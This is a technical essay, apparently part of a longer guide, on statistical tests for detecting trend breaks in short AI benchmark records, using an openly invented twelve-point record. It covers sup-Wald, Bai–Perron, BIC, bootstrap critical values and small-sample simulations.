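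The invented record's sup-Wald statistic of 11.94 would count as a break under Andrews's critical value of 11.72 but not under Kurozumi's 12.80. An analyst who uses 11.72 on a long trending series gets a false-alarm rate of roughly 8%, by interpolation between Kurozumi's 10% and 5% values. The error is small but avoidable, and it favors finding breaks. Using the correct value of 12.80 also lowers the test's power. A change in the line that a known-date test would find 80% of the time has a guaranteed detection rate of only 37%, and it would have to be about 38% larger to bring the guaranteed rate back to 80%.

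Even 12.80 is the wrong critical value if the 2012 claim is that progress sped up without a jump, because the two trend lines must then meet at the break date. Shi and Lund (2025) derive the null distribution for this case in *The Asymptotic Distribution for a Single Joinpoint Changepoint Model*. It is the distribution of the maximum of another random process, and they describe it as "rather unwieldy". A test for a jump between two parallel lines also needs its own critical values. Kurozumi warns against holding a coefficient fixed without strong grounds, because if that coefficient did change, the test tends to report a false break in the other one. A test that allows only a jump could therefore reject the null because the slope changed.

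Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, treats three trend models separately: a jump, a bend with the lines joined, and both at once. He provides formulas that approximate the critical values for each, so the analyst doesn't have to find the right table. He also addresses the possibility that the errors contain a unit root, a problem that much of the work since Vogelsang has studied. With a unit root, a random shock moves the series permanently instead of fading, so the series can drift away from any straight line for years and appear to have a break even though its average growth rate hasn't changed.

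Several tests try to keep the same false-alarm rate whether shocks fade or last. One by Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu estimates how persistent the errors are and treats them as fully persistent if the estimate is close enough to full persistence. Another, by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Robert Taylor, takes a weighted average of a test on the series and a test on its successive changes. Doornik's proposal uses the larger of two such test statistics. These methods suit a benchmark if a lucky result permanently raises the level from which later teams start. But estimating persistence takes data, and Doornik illustrates his methods with artificial series of 100 points. With only ten or twenty results, it is hard to distinguish a lasting shock from one that fades slowly.

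### Average and exponential versions

The sup-Wald test uses only the peak of the W curve. In 1994, Andrews and Werner Ploberger proposed two statistics that use the whole curve. The average version is simply the mean of W over all the dates searched. The exponential version is

ln[mean of exp(W/2)]

which gives large values of W much more weight, and so falls somewhere between the average and the maximum. Both have their own critical values, because they too combine many correlated statistics.

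Andrews and Ploberger looked for the tests with the best average power over all possible break dates. In long series, the average version is best for breaks whose size is close to zero, and the exponential version for larger ones. Both improve most on the maximum when W is fairly high at many dates but has no sharp peak, because the maximum then leaves out much of the evidence.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. The Stata manual says sup tests have "much less power" than the average and exponential versions. Casini and Perron recommend the sup or exponential version and advise against the average. They cite a comparison by Dukpa Kim and Perron, in which the average version was less efficient and the other two were equally good. Vogelsang also found that the average test can lose power in trend regressions as the break gets larger. In Kurozumi's simulations of trends with one break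 and 120 or 300 points, however, an average-type test was the most powerful of those that allow for up to three breaks. Part of the disagreement comes from how the tests are compared, since Andrews and Ploberger's optimality result concerns small breaks in very long series, and Kim and Perron used a different measure of efficiency. The exponential version is the safest default, because the Stata manual rates it above the sup test and Casini and Perron recommend it.

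(Casini and Perron also advise against tests based on a close relative of W, the Lagrange multiplier or LM statistic. The LM statistic estimates the noise as if there were no break, so a large break inflates its own noise estimate. In simulations by Vogelsang with serially correlated errors, the power of the sup-LM test could fall to zero as the break grew.)

The three versions can easily give different answers on the same data. In the Stata manual's example, a regression for the American federal funds rate with 222 quarterly observations, the sup-Wald test gives a p-value of 0.044 and the average test 0.147. The invented benchmark record gives the opposite result:

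| Version | Invented record | 5% critical value (trend, 15% trimming) | 1% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup | 11.94 | 12.80 | 16.54 |
| Exponential | 4.64 | 3.21 | 4.84 |
| Average | 7.26 | 4.61 | 6.89 |

The sup test narrowly fails to reject, while the average test rejects even at the 1% level. This is expected from a curve with two separate peaks and high values between them. But an analyst who ran all three tests and reported only the average test would be searching over tests as well as dates.

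The 1% rejection is also much weaker than it looks, because the critical values come from theory for long series. At one fixed date, a W of 7.26 has a p-value of 0.027 under the chi-square distribution but 0.076 under the exact F distribution for twelve results. The noise estimate in the denominator of W has only eight degrees of freedom, and when it is low by chance, W is too high at many dates at once. All three versions have this problem.

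### Trimming a record of twelve results

Fifteen percent of twelve is 1.8, and neither way of rounding it works well. Rounding down leaves only one result on one side of the earliest or latest break, which is too few to fit a line. If we round up to two, W can be computed, but a line through two points fits them perfectly, so a single odd result at the end of the record can set the slope of its whole segment. Requiring three results on each side gives each segment at least one spare degree of freedom, but it raises the trimming to 25% and leaves only seven candidate dates.

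For the invented record, the choice between two and three results does not change the statistic, because the largest W is at 2014 either way. It does change the critical value, which is lower when there are fewer candidate dates. Hidalgo and Seo object that two analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different trimming, and in their simulations both the size and the power of the test varied with that choice. They propose a test that searches the whole sample. But Casini and Perron say that untrimmed tests usually perform poorly in finite samples, so this one is unlikely to help with a record of twelve results.

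Trimming can also exclude 2012 from the search. A benchmark that began in 2010 and produced one result a year, like the ImageNet contest, would have only two results before 2012. If it eventually had twenty results, 15% trimming would require at least three on each side of a break, so the search would begin in 2013. The test could still reject because of a break in 2012, which would also affect the statistics at later dates, but it could not select 2012 as the break date. Adding recent results makes this worse, because 15% trimming then removes more results from each end while the number before 2012 stays the same. Hidalgo and Seo show that if a break falls within about √n results of either end, the usual tests may miss it even in an arbitrarily long series. For twelve results √n is about 3.5, so the theoretical guarantee covers only breaks near the middle.

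With so few candidate dates, the Bonferroni correction is an attractive, though much cruder, alternative. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of dates searched. It needs no table of random paths, and it works with trends, uneven dates and any number of results above four, as long as the errors are independent and normal with constant variance. The smallest p-value in the invented record is 0.026, at 2014, so a search over all nine dates gives 9 × 0.026, or about 0.23. This is an upper limit because the nine tests overlap heavily, so the true p-value lies between 0.026 and 0.23. Narrowing that range requires a simulation with the record's own dates.

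Searching fewer dates requires a smaller correction. If the analyst had decided in advance to search only 2012, 2013 and 2014, the corrected p-value would be at most 0.078. To reject at the 5% level with three dates, the largest W would have to exceed 14.3, compared with 8.9 for a single date and 21.3 for all nine.

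## Estimating several breaks: the Bai–Perron method and selection by BIC

A benchmark's trend may change more than once. For example, progress could speed up when neural networks reach a field, then return to its old rate a few years later. A test for a single break can easily miss this pattern because the first and last stretches have the same slope. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1995) presents a method for estimating several break dates together and testing how many there are. The 1998 journal version became a standard reference in economics. The method was designed for long series, and many analysts instead choose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs no table of critical values.

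### Finding the dates

Suppose the record is known to have two breaks, which divide it into three segments, each with its own line. For any pair of dates, the analyst can fit the three lines and add up their squared residuals. The estimated break dates are the pair with the smallest total. The analyst also sets a minimum segment length, which serves the same purpose as trimming in the sup-Wald test.

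Trying every combination takes too long on a long series. With 100 points and five breaks there are about 72 million placements. But 100 points contain only 5,050 different segments, and every placement is a combination of six of them. Perron (1997), in *L'estimation de modèles avec changements structurels multiples*, explains how dynamic programming exploits this. The program computes the squared error of each segment once and stores it. It then builds up the best placement one break at a time:

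best(m, n) = minimum over j of [best(m − 1, j) + SSR(j + 1, n)]

Here best(m, n) is the smallest total squared error for the first n results with m breaks, and SSR(j + 1, n) is the squared error of a single line fitted to results j + 1 to n. According to *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003), the number of regressions grows at most with the square of the series length, however many breaks there are.

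If each segment of the invented twelve-point record must contain at least three results, the last step of the search for two breaks has only four cases. Each break year below is the first year of a new segment.

| Second break | Best first break | Squared error before the second break | Squared error after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2009 | 0.0300 | 0.0349 | 0.0649 |
| 2013 | 2010 | 0.0270 | 0.0280 | 0.0550 |
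| 2014 | 2010 | 0.0390 | 0.0120 | 0.0510 |
| 2015 | 2010 | 0.0550 | 0.0067 | 0.0617 |

The best pair is 2010 and 2014.

This shortcut works only if each segment can be fitted independently of the others, which is not the case when the lines have to meet at the break. Estima's *BAIPERRON Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics program RATS, warns that the method cannot handle a trend whose slope changes without a jump. On a short record this is a minor inconvenience, since one can fit a bend at each date in turn and keep the best fit.

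### Testing how many breaks there are

The simplest test compares a model with no breaks to one with a fixed number of breaks, k. It takes the best placement of k breaks, computes an F statistic for the coefficients they add, and uses a critical value that allows for the search over all placements.

Analysts rarely know the number of breaks, k, in advance. A double-maximum test computes the statistic for every k up to some limit, usually five, and takes the largest value. UDmax leaves the statistics unweighted, while WDmax weights them so that the marginal p-values are equal across k. Casini and Perron call these tests arguably the most useful for deciding whether there is any break, because they have almost as much power as a test that assumes the correct number.

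To count the breaks, Bai and Perron test l breaks against l + 1. The analyst searches each existing segment for one more break and checks whether the best addition improves the fit by more than such a search would by chance. The analyst starts at l = 0 and raises l by one until the test fails to reject l breaks.

This sequence can stop too early. Estima's manual gives an example in which 40 years of British inflation are regressed on the previous year's inflation. The F statistic for adding a first break is only 2.67, which would not be significant even if the date had been fixed in advance, while the statistic for adding a second is 7.71. A sequence that starts at zero breaks would stop after the first test and miss the second break. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a double-maximum test and, if it rejects the hypothesis of no breaks, following it with a sequence that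 starts from at least one break.

They also mention a 2017 result by Yang that matters for benchmarks. In many long series with several breaks, one can estimate the dates one at a time, because a single-break fit converges on one of the true dates. Yang showed that this fails for breaks in a linear trend, so those dates have to be estimated jointly.

Even with plenty of data, the procedures can give different numbers of breaks. The makers of the statistics program EViews demonstrate them on 103 quarterly values of the American real interest rate. The sequential test finds three breaks, the largest significant k is five, the double-maximum tests point to one, and BIC selects two. All of them indicate at least one break, which is much easier to establish than the number of breaks.

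### How precisely a break can be dated

The theory behind the confidence interval for a break date assumes that the series grows longer while each segment keeps its share of the total. The estimated break fraction, such as "40% of the way through", then converges on the true fraction. But Perron explains that the error in the date itself, counted in observations, stays within some bound without shrinking to zero as the series grows.

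This happens because only results near the break help to date it. Ten more results from the 2020s would do little to settle whether a jump came in 2012 or 2013.

The precision of an estimated break date depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise. Suppose a series has no trend, its level shifts by δ, and its noise has standard deviation σ. If we place the break j results too late, we compare those j results with the wrong level. This adds jδ² to the squared error on average, but noise can add or subtract around 2δσ√j, so it can hide the mistake as long as j is below about 4(σ/δ)². In long series with fairly small shifts, the full theory gives a 95% interval of about 11(σ/δ)² results on either side of the estimate. By this formula, a jump of 3σ can be dated to within about one result. For a jump of σ, the interval extends eleven results each way, which covers the whole of a twelve-point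 record.

Casini and Perron warn that these intervals contain the true date less often than they should when breaks are small. An alternative method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller has more accurate coverage, but its intervals can include the entire sample even when the break is large, for instance when errors are serially correlated. The usual approximation, which treats the change as small, is poor for a change in the slope of a trend.

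### What is left with twelve results

With twelve results and at least three per segment, one break can be placed in seven ways, two breaks in ten, and three breaks in only one way, at 2009, 2012 and 2015. A program set to find three breaks in such a record would therefore report a break in 2012 whatever the data were. On the invented record, these three breaks give a squared error of 0.0633, worse than the 0.0607 of the best single break. A double-maximum test with the usual limit of five breaks is impossible here.

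With two breaks, the program can choose among dates, but the fitted lines mean very little. The best placement has four results in each segment, and the slopes are practically indistinguishable, at 0.11, 0.14 and 0.16 a year, each with a standard error of about 0.04. The fit improves mainly because the line drops by 0.11 in 2010 and jumps by 0.16 in 2014, and nobody would take the drop seriously as AI history. One of the next-best placements, with breaks in 2010 and 2013, fits well partly because its three middle results (0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) happen to lie exactly on a line and so contribute no error.

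Adding a second break barely improves the fit (F = 0.57), but the test also had little chance of detecting one. Even with both dates fixed in advance, a second break would have had to remove 63% of the remaining squared error to be significant at the 5% level. With the first break in 2014, the four later results are also too few to split again, so the sequential test can only check for another break before 2014.

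The published critical values and confidence intervals aren't justified for records this short, because both assume that every segment is long. An estimated count of two or three breaks is close to meaningless. Only the search for one break remains usable, with critical values simulated for the record's own dates.

### Selection by BIC

BIC gives each model a score, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest one:

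BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln(n)

The first term falls as the squared error S gets smaller, and the second charges ln(n) for each of the p parameters. In Perron's version, every break date counts as a parameter along with the coefficients. (He divides the whole formula by n, which does not affect the choice.)

Take a single bend with no jump. It adds two parameters, the slope change and the date. With S₀ for the squared error of the straight line and S₁ for that of the best bend, BIC prefers the bend if

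n ln(S₀/S₁) > 2 ln(n)

For twelve results, this requires S₀/S₁ to exceed 12^(1/6), or 1.513. The bent line has three coefficients, which leaves 9 degrees of freedom, so the F statistic for the slope change is 9(S₀/S₁ − 1). BIC therefore selects the bent line when F exceeds 9 × 0.513, or about 4.6.

A 5% test requires a larger F statistic than BIC does. The critical value is 5.12 for a bend at one date fixed in advance. If the bend can fall in any year from 2008 to 2015, the critical value rises to between about 7 and 10, based on bounds on the largest of the eight overlapping F statistics. By the same calculation, BIC would report a bend in somewhere between 10% and 20% of records that have none, even if the errors are independent.

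BIC is this lenient only on short records. The F it requires for a single bend rises with the number of results:

| Results | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F needed | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

In Perron's simulations with 100 points and independent errors, BIC wrongly found breaks only about 5% of the time, but we can't assume the same rate for a record of twelve points.

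The gap is wider for a break in both level and slope. BIC counts three extra parameters and accepts the break once W exceeds 6.9, compared with Kurozumi's sup-Wald threshold of 12.80. The invented record falls between the two, with a W of 11.94:

| Model | Squared error | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.1513 | 2 | −47.5 |
| One bend without a jump (2011) | 0.0727 | 4 | −51.3 |
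| One break in level and slope (2014) | 0.0607 | 5 | −51.0 |
| Two breaks (2010, 2014) | 0.0510 | 8 | −45.7 |
| Three breaks (2009, 2012, 2015) | 0.0633 | 11 | −35.6 |

BIC rejects the straight line but barely distinguishes a gentle bend in 2011 from a jump in 2014, and the two would imply quite different things about deep learning. The F statistic for the bend is 9.7, which gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.05 after allowing for the search for the break date. A test designed for a bend would therefore probably also reject the straight line on this record.

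Software does not always count the break dates as parameters when it computes BIC. The BIC values in Estima's inflation example match a formula that counts only the coefficients. On Perron's scale, they are −6.99 for no break, −6.94 for one and −7.13 for two, so BIC selects two breaks. If each date also counts as a parameter, the value for two breaks rises to −6.95 and BIC selects no break. For a bend in a twelve-point record, not counting the date lowers the F needed to select the bend from 4.6 to 2.1. Anyone who reports a break chosen by BIC should therefore say which formula the program used.

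The minimum segment length matters just as much. Estima cautions that BIC can keep falling as breaks are added if segments may be very short. By default, RATS allows segments with as many points as coefficients, which is two for a line. Five breaks would then split a twelve-point record into six pairs, and a line would fit each pair perfectly. S would be zero and BIC would be minus infinity, so an analyst who allowed five breaks would always find five.

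A stricter criterion called LWZ, after Liu, Wu and Zidek, selects no breaks in the inflation example. Its penalty per parameter grows faster with the length of the series than BIC's does. The penalty is smaller than BIC's below about 20 points, but LWZ also divides the squared error by the remaining degrees of freedom instead of by n. With twelve results, LWZ therefore requires a higher F for a bend than BIC does, but the required value of 6.8 is still at or below the range for a 5% search.

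### BIC as a rough Bayes factor

BIC's formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. Each probability is an average over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. A model with an extra parameter spreads its bets over more possibilities, most of which fit badly, and so its average suffers. The charge of ln(n) per parameter approximates this loss, which gives

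Bayes factor ≈ exp(difference in BIC / 2)

For the invented record, the bend's BIC is 3.8 lower than the straight line's, so the Bayes factor is about 6.8 in favour of a bend. The BIC approximation drops terms that do not grow with n. These terms hardly matter in a series of thousands of points, but they can change the answer noticeably in a series of twelve.

A Bayes factor measures only how strongly the data favor a bend over a straight line. To get the odds that the trend bent, we multiply it by the prior odds, the odds we would have given before seeing the record. If a bend and a straight line seemed equally likely beforehand, a factor of 6.8 makes the probability of a bend 87%. If only one benchmark in ten has a bend, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the same factor makes the probability 43%.

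Picking the model with the lowest BIC amounts to assuming even prior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 9 for a bend, F would have to reach about 10.6 instead of 4.6 for the bend to be more likely than not, a slightly stricter threshold than that of a search at the 5% level. Like the date in a Chow test, the prior has to come from outside the record, because otherwise the same results would count twice. It could come, for example, from how often the trends on comparable benchmarks have bent.

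Treating the date as one more parameter is the crudest part of the approximation. With eight candidate years there is a better way, which is to compute a Bayes factor for a bend in each year, charging only for the slope change, and average the eight. This gives a factor of about 11 if every year from 2008 to 2015 was equally likely beforehand. It also gives a probability for each year, assuming that there was a single bend:

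| Year of the bend | 2008–2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 18% | 5% |

So even someone certain that the invented trend bent should put the chance that it bent in 2012 at only about one in five. An analyst with good independent reasons to consider only 2012 would get a Bayes factor of 16 for a bend in that year.

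## What simulations show about false alarms and missed breaks in small samples

The sup-Wald and Bai–Perron tests take their critical values from theory for long series, but benchmark records are short. Simulation can show how much this matters. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series from a known formula, called the data-generating process, and runs the test on each one. The share of rejections estimates the test's size if the series have no break, and its power if they do.

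Economists have mostly simulated break tests on series of 50 to 100 points, with the break date unknown. Linden's medical simulations use as few as 20 points, but they assume a known date. Searching for a break at an unknown date in twelve benchmark results is harder than either task, so both kinds of study make the tests look more reliable than they would be on benchmark records.

### Missed breaks at 100 points

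In *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, El-Shagi and Giesen (2010) compared the common tests on series of 100 observations. Each series followed y = 0.5x + noise, where x was a random variable rather than the date. In the series with a break, the coefficient of 0.5 changed at the midpoint. The tests searched for a break in observations 16 to 85. They generated 10,000 series for each of 100 break sizes, plus another 100,000 without a break.

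El-Shagi and Giesen set the size of each break by how significant it would be if the analyst knew its date and estimated the change exactly. A break that would be significant at the 5% level is a change of 0.028 in the coefficient, or 1.98 standard errors. The best two tests, the average and exponential versions of the LM test, found fewer than 40% of such breaks when run at that same level.

That figure should be judged against the roughly 50% of these breaks that a test with a known break date would find. Such a test misses about half because the estimate falls below the true value about as often as above it, and only the estimates above it are significant. Searching for the break date therefore lowered the detection rate from about 50% to under 40%, even with 100 observations and well-behaved noise.

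The older CUSUM test did far worse. It adds up a series' forecast errors and reports a break when the running total drifts too far from zero. At the 10% level it found only 25% of the largest breaks in the study, and a version based on ordinary regression residuals found 50%. A test given the break date in advance would have found about 96%.

The sup-LM test falsely rejected the hypothesis of no break only about two thirds as often as its nominal level implies, which reduced its power. After adjusting for its true size, El-Shagi and Giesen found it roughly as powerful as the average and exponential versions. At the 5% level the average version was the most powerful, but it beat the exponential one by only about two percentage points. This is weak evidence against Casini and Perron's advice to avoid average tests, because the advantage is small and x was not a trend.

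The study also simulated less well-behaved noise. Kurtosis measures how prone a distribution is to extreme values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With a kurtosis of 10.9, the average and exponential tests still gave false alarms about 5% of the time at the 5% level. With a kurtosis of 735, they gave false alarms 6.2% and 7.3% of the time, and at the 1% level the exponential test's false-alarm rate was almost three times the nominal rate. Making the noise lopsided did not distort the rates further. A permanent increase in the size of the noise halfway through distorted them more, especially for the sup and exponential tests and less for the average test.

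The finding about the size of the noise is probably the more worrying one for benchmarks. If benchmark results scatter more widely around the trend after a field becomes popular, a test for a change in the trend may react to the change in scatter.

### False alarms when shocks persist

The errors in all of these experiments were uncorrelated from one observation to the next. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) studied series in which each value equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous value, plus new noise. When ρ is near 1, shocks fade so slowly that they can look like level shifts.

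For each value of ρ, they generated 5,000 series of 100 points with no break and tested each series for a change in the constant, using a sup-Wald test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time. The first column uses Andrews's critical values, and the others use critical values from four kinds of bootstrap, a method that builds artificial series from the data's residuals.

| ρ | Andrews | Fixed-regressor | Sieve | Wild | Bias-adjusted wild |
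|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 32.0% | 34.0% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 43.4% | 46.2% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

With Andrews's values and a ρ of 0.99, the test produced false alarms in more than half of the unbroken series, even though the regression already modelled persistence with a term for the previous value. The problem is worse in shorter series, according to O'Reilly and Whelan, and switching to the average or exponential test does not avoid it.

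Diebold and Chen (1996) had found the same problem earlier, in *Testing structural stability with endogenous breakpoint*. Their detailed results were milder because their main experiments left out the constant, but they noted that including one could make the distortions extremely large.

Diebold and Chen recommended the sieve bootstrap as a remedy. The method fits the model without a break, draws at random from the residuals, and feeds the draws back through the fitted model to produce a new series. Because the new series is about as persistent as the original and contains no break, computing the largest W in each of a few hundred such series shows how high W gets by chance. O'Reilly and Whelan used 399 artificial series for each critical value.

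The fixed-regressor bootstrap, which Hansen proposed in 2000, keeps the explanatory variables fixed and generates new values only for y. Here one of the explanatory variables is the previous value of y, so the artificial y doesn't have the persistence of the original. As a result, the method does no better than Andrews's table.

The wild bootstrap is a variation on the sieve for noise whose size changes over time. It leaves each residual at its original date and flips its sign with probability one half, so noisy periods stay noisy. When O'Reilly and Whelan tripled the standard deviation of the noise halfway through, with ρ at 0.95, false alarms rose to 57% with Andrews's values and 27% with the sieve, but only 16% with the wild bootstrap.

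The last version also corrects the least-squares estimate of ρ, which tends to be too low in short series. This brought the rate down to 12.5%, close to the intended 10%.

(The obvious fix for changing noise, a standard error designed to be robust to it, can make things worse. With steady noise and a ρ of 0.99, a joint test that used robust standard errors and Andrews's values gave false alarms 80% of the time.)

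A test can avoid false alarms by never finding a break, so it also matters whether these bootstraps can detect real ones. O'Reilly and Whelan didn't simulate this, but they applied the methods to inflation data. For the euro area, Andrews's values gave a p-value of 0.013 for a shift in the constant, but the sieve and wild bootstraps did not find the shift significant. For the United States, the wild bootstrap found a significant fall in the persistence of inflation, from 0.95 to 0.77, with the break in 1981. This suggests that the wild bootstrap can detect a fairly moderate change, at least in a long quarterly series.

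Bai and Perron (2012), in *Multiple Structural Change Models*, a chapter first published in 2006, used simulation to examine how their tests for multiple breaks, confidence intervals for break dates and estimates of the number of breaks behave in finite samples. Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, concluded from it that the method works well in large samples but that both size and power are substantially distorted in smaller ones.

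Antoshin and colleagues simulated new critical values for each sample they tested instead of using the published tables. They report that this performed substantially better for most data-generating processes in samples as small as 50. That supports the method, but 50 points is still several times the length of a typical benchmark record. Correct critical values also cannot supply information that a short record doesn't contain.

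### Detecting a speed-up in artificial AI data

The most relevant experiment for AI is much more encouraging. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues report that their method detects a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months under moderate noise. That finding alone does not show that a decade of benchmark results is enough to find a break in 2012.

The experiment had far more data than a single benchmark provides. In the example settings, 600 artificial models appear between 2020 and 2030, or about 60 a year. Each model has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, excluding any scores close to 0% or 100%. The models' true capability rises linearly until 2027 and then twice as fast. The method estimates each model's capability from the scores alone, selects mainly the frontier models, and fits a trend with one break at whatever date fits best.

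Three months after the break, about 15 new models have roughly 110 scores between them, on top of seven years of earlier data. A record with one result a year would take 15 years to add 15 points.

The noise is also small. In the example settings, capability grows by 0.35 units a year and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about seven weeks of progress. For a benchmark whose error rate falls by 10% a year, with a σ of 0.2 on the log scale, the noise equals almost two years of progress, about thirteen times as much. Noise had the largest effect in the study's own results. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection 4.1 times slower on average. The second-largest effect came from whether all of the models sped up or only some of them, with detection 27% faster when all of them did.

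The bigger problem is that Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration as detected when the later slope divided by the earlier slope exceeded a threshold. This is not a significance test, because a ratio of 2.5 counts the same whether the later slope is estimated from four models or four hundred.

On artificial data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose one in ten monitored periods contains a real acceleration, and the method catches every one. With a 38% false-alarm rate, only about 23% of its alarms would be real.

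The false alarms probably also help explain the quick detection. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data, they used a ratio of 2 as the threshold. If the experiments used the same threshold, an artificial doubling would have a true ratio exactly at the threshold, and the method would detect it only when noise pushed the estimate over. A slope fitted to a few weeks of results is very noisy, so this would tend to happen soon. This would also help explain why larger accelerations took about as long to detect as a doubling, which surprised the researchers.

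A few of the settings are unclear because the main text and the appendix disagree. The main text says that 25% of models accelerated in the narrower scenario, the appendix says 10%, and the two list different sizes of acceleration. The simulated noise was normal and independent, but three of four statistical tests on the residuals from real models rejected normality. The researchers call the method "ad hoc" and recommend it as a monitoring tool whose alarms need supporting evidence, which seems right. The experiment shows that combining many benchmarks can make a break much easier to find, but it provides no evidence that one can be found in a single record.

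### From 100 points to twelve

Some of these problems become much worse in a record with ten to twenty results, and a little algebra shows why.

The sup-LM test, which was merely cautious at 100 points, stops working altogether. For a break in level and slope, its statistic at each date is

LM = n(S − S₁ − S₂) / S

where S, S₁ and S₂ are the squared errors from the Chow test. Splitting the line can't remove more than all of the squared error, so LM is never larger than n. With twelve results its maximum is 12, which is below Kurozumi's critical value of 12.80 for a trend. A sup-LM test with that critical value could never find a break in this record, even if the results fell perfectly on two different lines. With twenty results, a rejection requires the split to remove at least 64% of the squared error, compared with 44% for the sup-Wald test.

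The sup-Wald test has the opposite weakness. At one fixed date in a very long series without a break, W exceeds 12.80 only 0.17% of the time. With twelve results, it does so 2.2% of the time, because the noise estimate in the denominator is sometimes far too low. Over the nine possible break dates, the false-alarm rate must be between 2.2% and 20%. The two tests share a critical value and are equivalent in long series, but they behave very differently with twelve results.

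Serial correlation adds to the false alarms. O'Reilly and Whelan's regressions included the previous value, whereas an ordinary trend line treats the errors as independent. Suppose there are twelve annual results, a break fixed in advance at the midpoint, and a correlation of 0.5 between one year's error and the next. The true standard error of the slope change is then 0.44σ a year, but the regression typically gives about 0.25σ. Correlated errors make each segment's slope less reliable, while also making the points scatter less around the fitted line.

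The next table shows roughly how this affects a t test on the slope change. The last column shows the correction applied to the invented record, whose slope change in 2012 had a t of 2.93.

| True ρ | Typical inflation of t | False alarms in a 5% test | p-value for the invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 13% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 21% | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 31% | 0.21 |

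(These figures come from the expected variances, with the ordinary t distribution after rescaling. A simulation would give slightly different ones.)

A fairly mild error correlation of 0.3 makes the invented record's speed-up insignificant, even when the break date is chosen in advance. Searching over several dates gives more chances to mistake a run of correlated errors for a break.

The sieve bootstrap estimates ρ and corrects for it. This works reasonably well with 100 points but less well with twelve, because the fitted line follows the errors and absorbs much of their correlation. With twelve points, the correlation between successive residuals from a single line averages about 0.16 when the true ρ is 0.5, and about −0.17 when the errors are independent. The estimate also varies by roughly 0.25 from one record to the next, so a typical result for a ρ of 0.5 could easily come from independent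 errors, and vice versa.

A bootstrap that used the 0.16 estimate without correction would generate artificial records with too little persistence and set the critical value too low. The bias correction helps on average but can't reduce the scatter of the estimates, so an analyst with one short record can't measure ρ well enough to know the test's false-alarm rate. The sensible alternative is to calculate the result for several plausible values of ρ and see whether the conclusion changes.

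### A simulation for one record

Although the published studies don't cover ten to twenty uneven dates, an analyst can run the missing simulation on an ordinary laptop. This procedure uses the record's own dates, in the same spirit as Antoshin and colleagues' sample-specific critical values:

1. Before computing anything, write down the scale for the scores, the test statistic and the candidate break dates. Each candidate should leave at least three results on both sides.
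2. Draw a random error for each date in the record, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Start with independent errors.
3. Compute W at every candidate date for this artificial record, and keep the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten thousand times. The value that only 5% of the runs exceed is the critical value for this record. The share of runs with a statistic at least as large as the real one is the p-value.
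5. To find the power, add a break of a chosen size to each artificial record and count how often the statistic exceeds the critical value from step 4.
6. Repeat everything with correlated errors, e.g. with ρ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The artificial records in step 2 don't need a trend, because adding the same straight line to every record doesn't change the squared error of the one-line or two-line fit. Multiplying all the errors by a constant doesn't change W, because the constant cancels out. So the analyst can get a critical value without knowing the true slope or the true σ.

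Step 5 does require a σ. In the invented record, σ is about 0.1 and the old slope is about 0.09 a year. Since the artificial errors have a standard deviation of 1, doubling the rate of progress in 2012 means adding about 0.9 times the number of years since 2012. The estimate of σ should come from the residuals around two lines, because a real break would inflate the residuals around a single one. With so few results the estimate is still rough, so it helps to try half and twice that value as well.

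When results are unevenly dated, step 6 can set the correlation between two errors to ρ^g, where g is the gap between them in years. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.84 for errors three months apart, 0.5 for errors a year apart and 0.125 for errors three years apart. A cluster of results from 2015 therefore provides little more information than a single result if they all build on one system.

Programming mistakes are easy to make in a simulation like this, but there is a simple check. With twelve results, independent errors and only one candidate date, the simulated 5% critical value should be close to 8.9, the exact value from the F distribution. If it isn't, the code has a mistake. Ten thousand runs are enough for most purposes, since they give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points on a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.4 points on a power of 80%. By comparison, a bootstrap with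 399 runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points on a p-value of 5%.

The analyst should then report the p-value and the power for every ρ, including values that weaken the result. A break that is significant with independent errors but not with a ρ of 0.3 is weak evidence unless there is outside reason to think the errors are independent.

Most importantly, this procedure leaves out how a state-of-the-art record comes about. A more faithful version would generate every published attempt and keep only those that beat all earlier results. The shortcut in step 2 would then no longer work, because the number and dates of the surviving attempts depend on the slope and the noise. The analyst would have to assume a rate of progress, a σ and a number of attempts per year, and try several values of each.

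## How state-of-the-art records depart from the tests' assumptions

A break test treats each result as a point on a trend line plus an independent, normally distributed error. State-of-the-art records don't fit this description, because they leave out lower results and so never fall. If the trend rose by 0.1 a year on the log-error scale, with independent normal errors and a σ of 0.2, each annual result would have a 36% chance of landing below the one before, and a series of twelve results would fall about four times.

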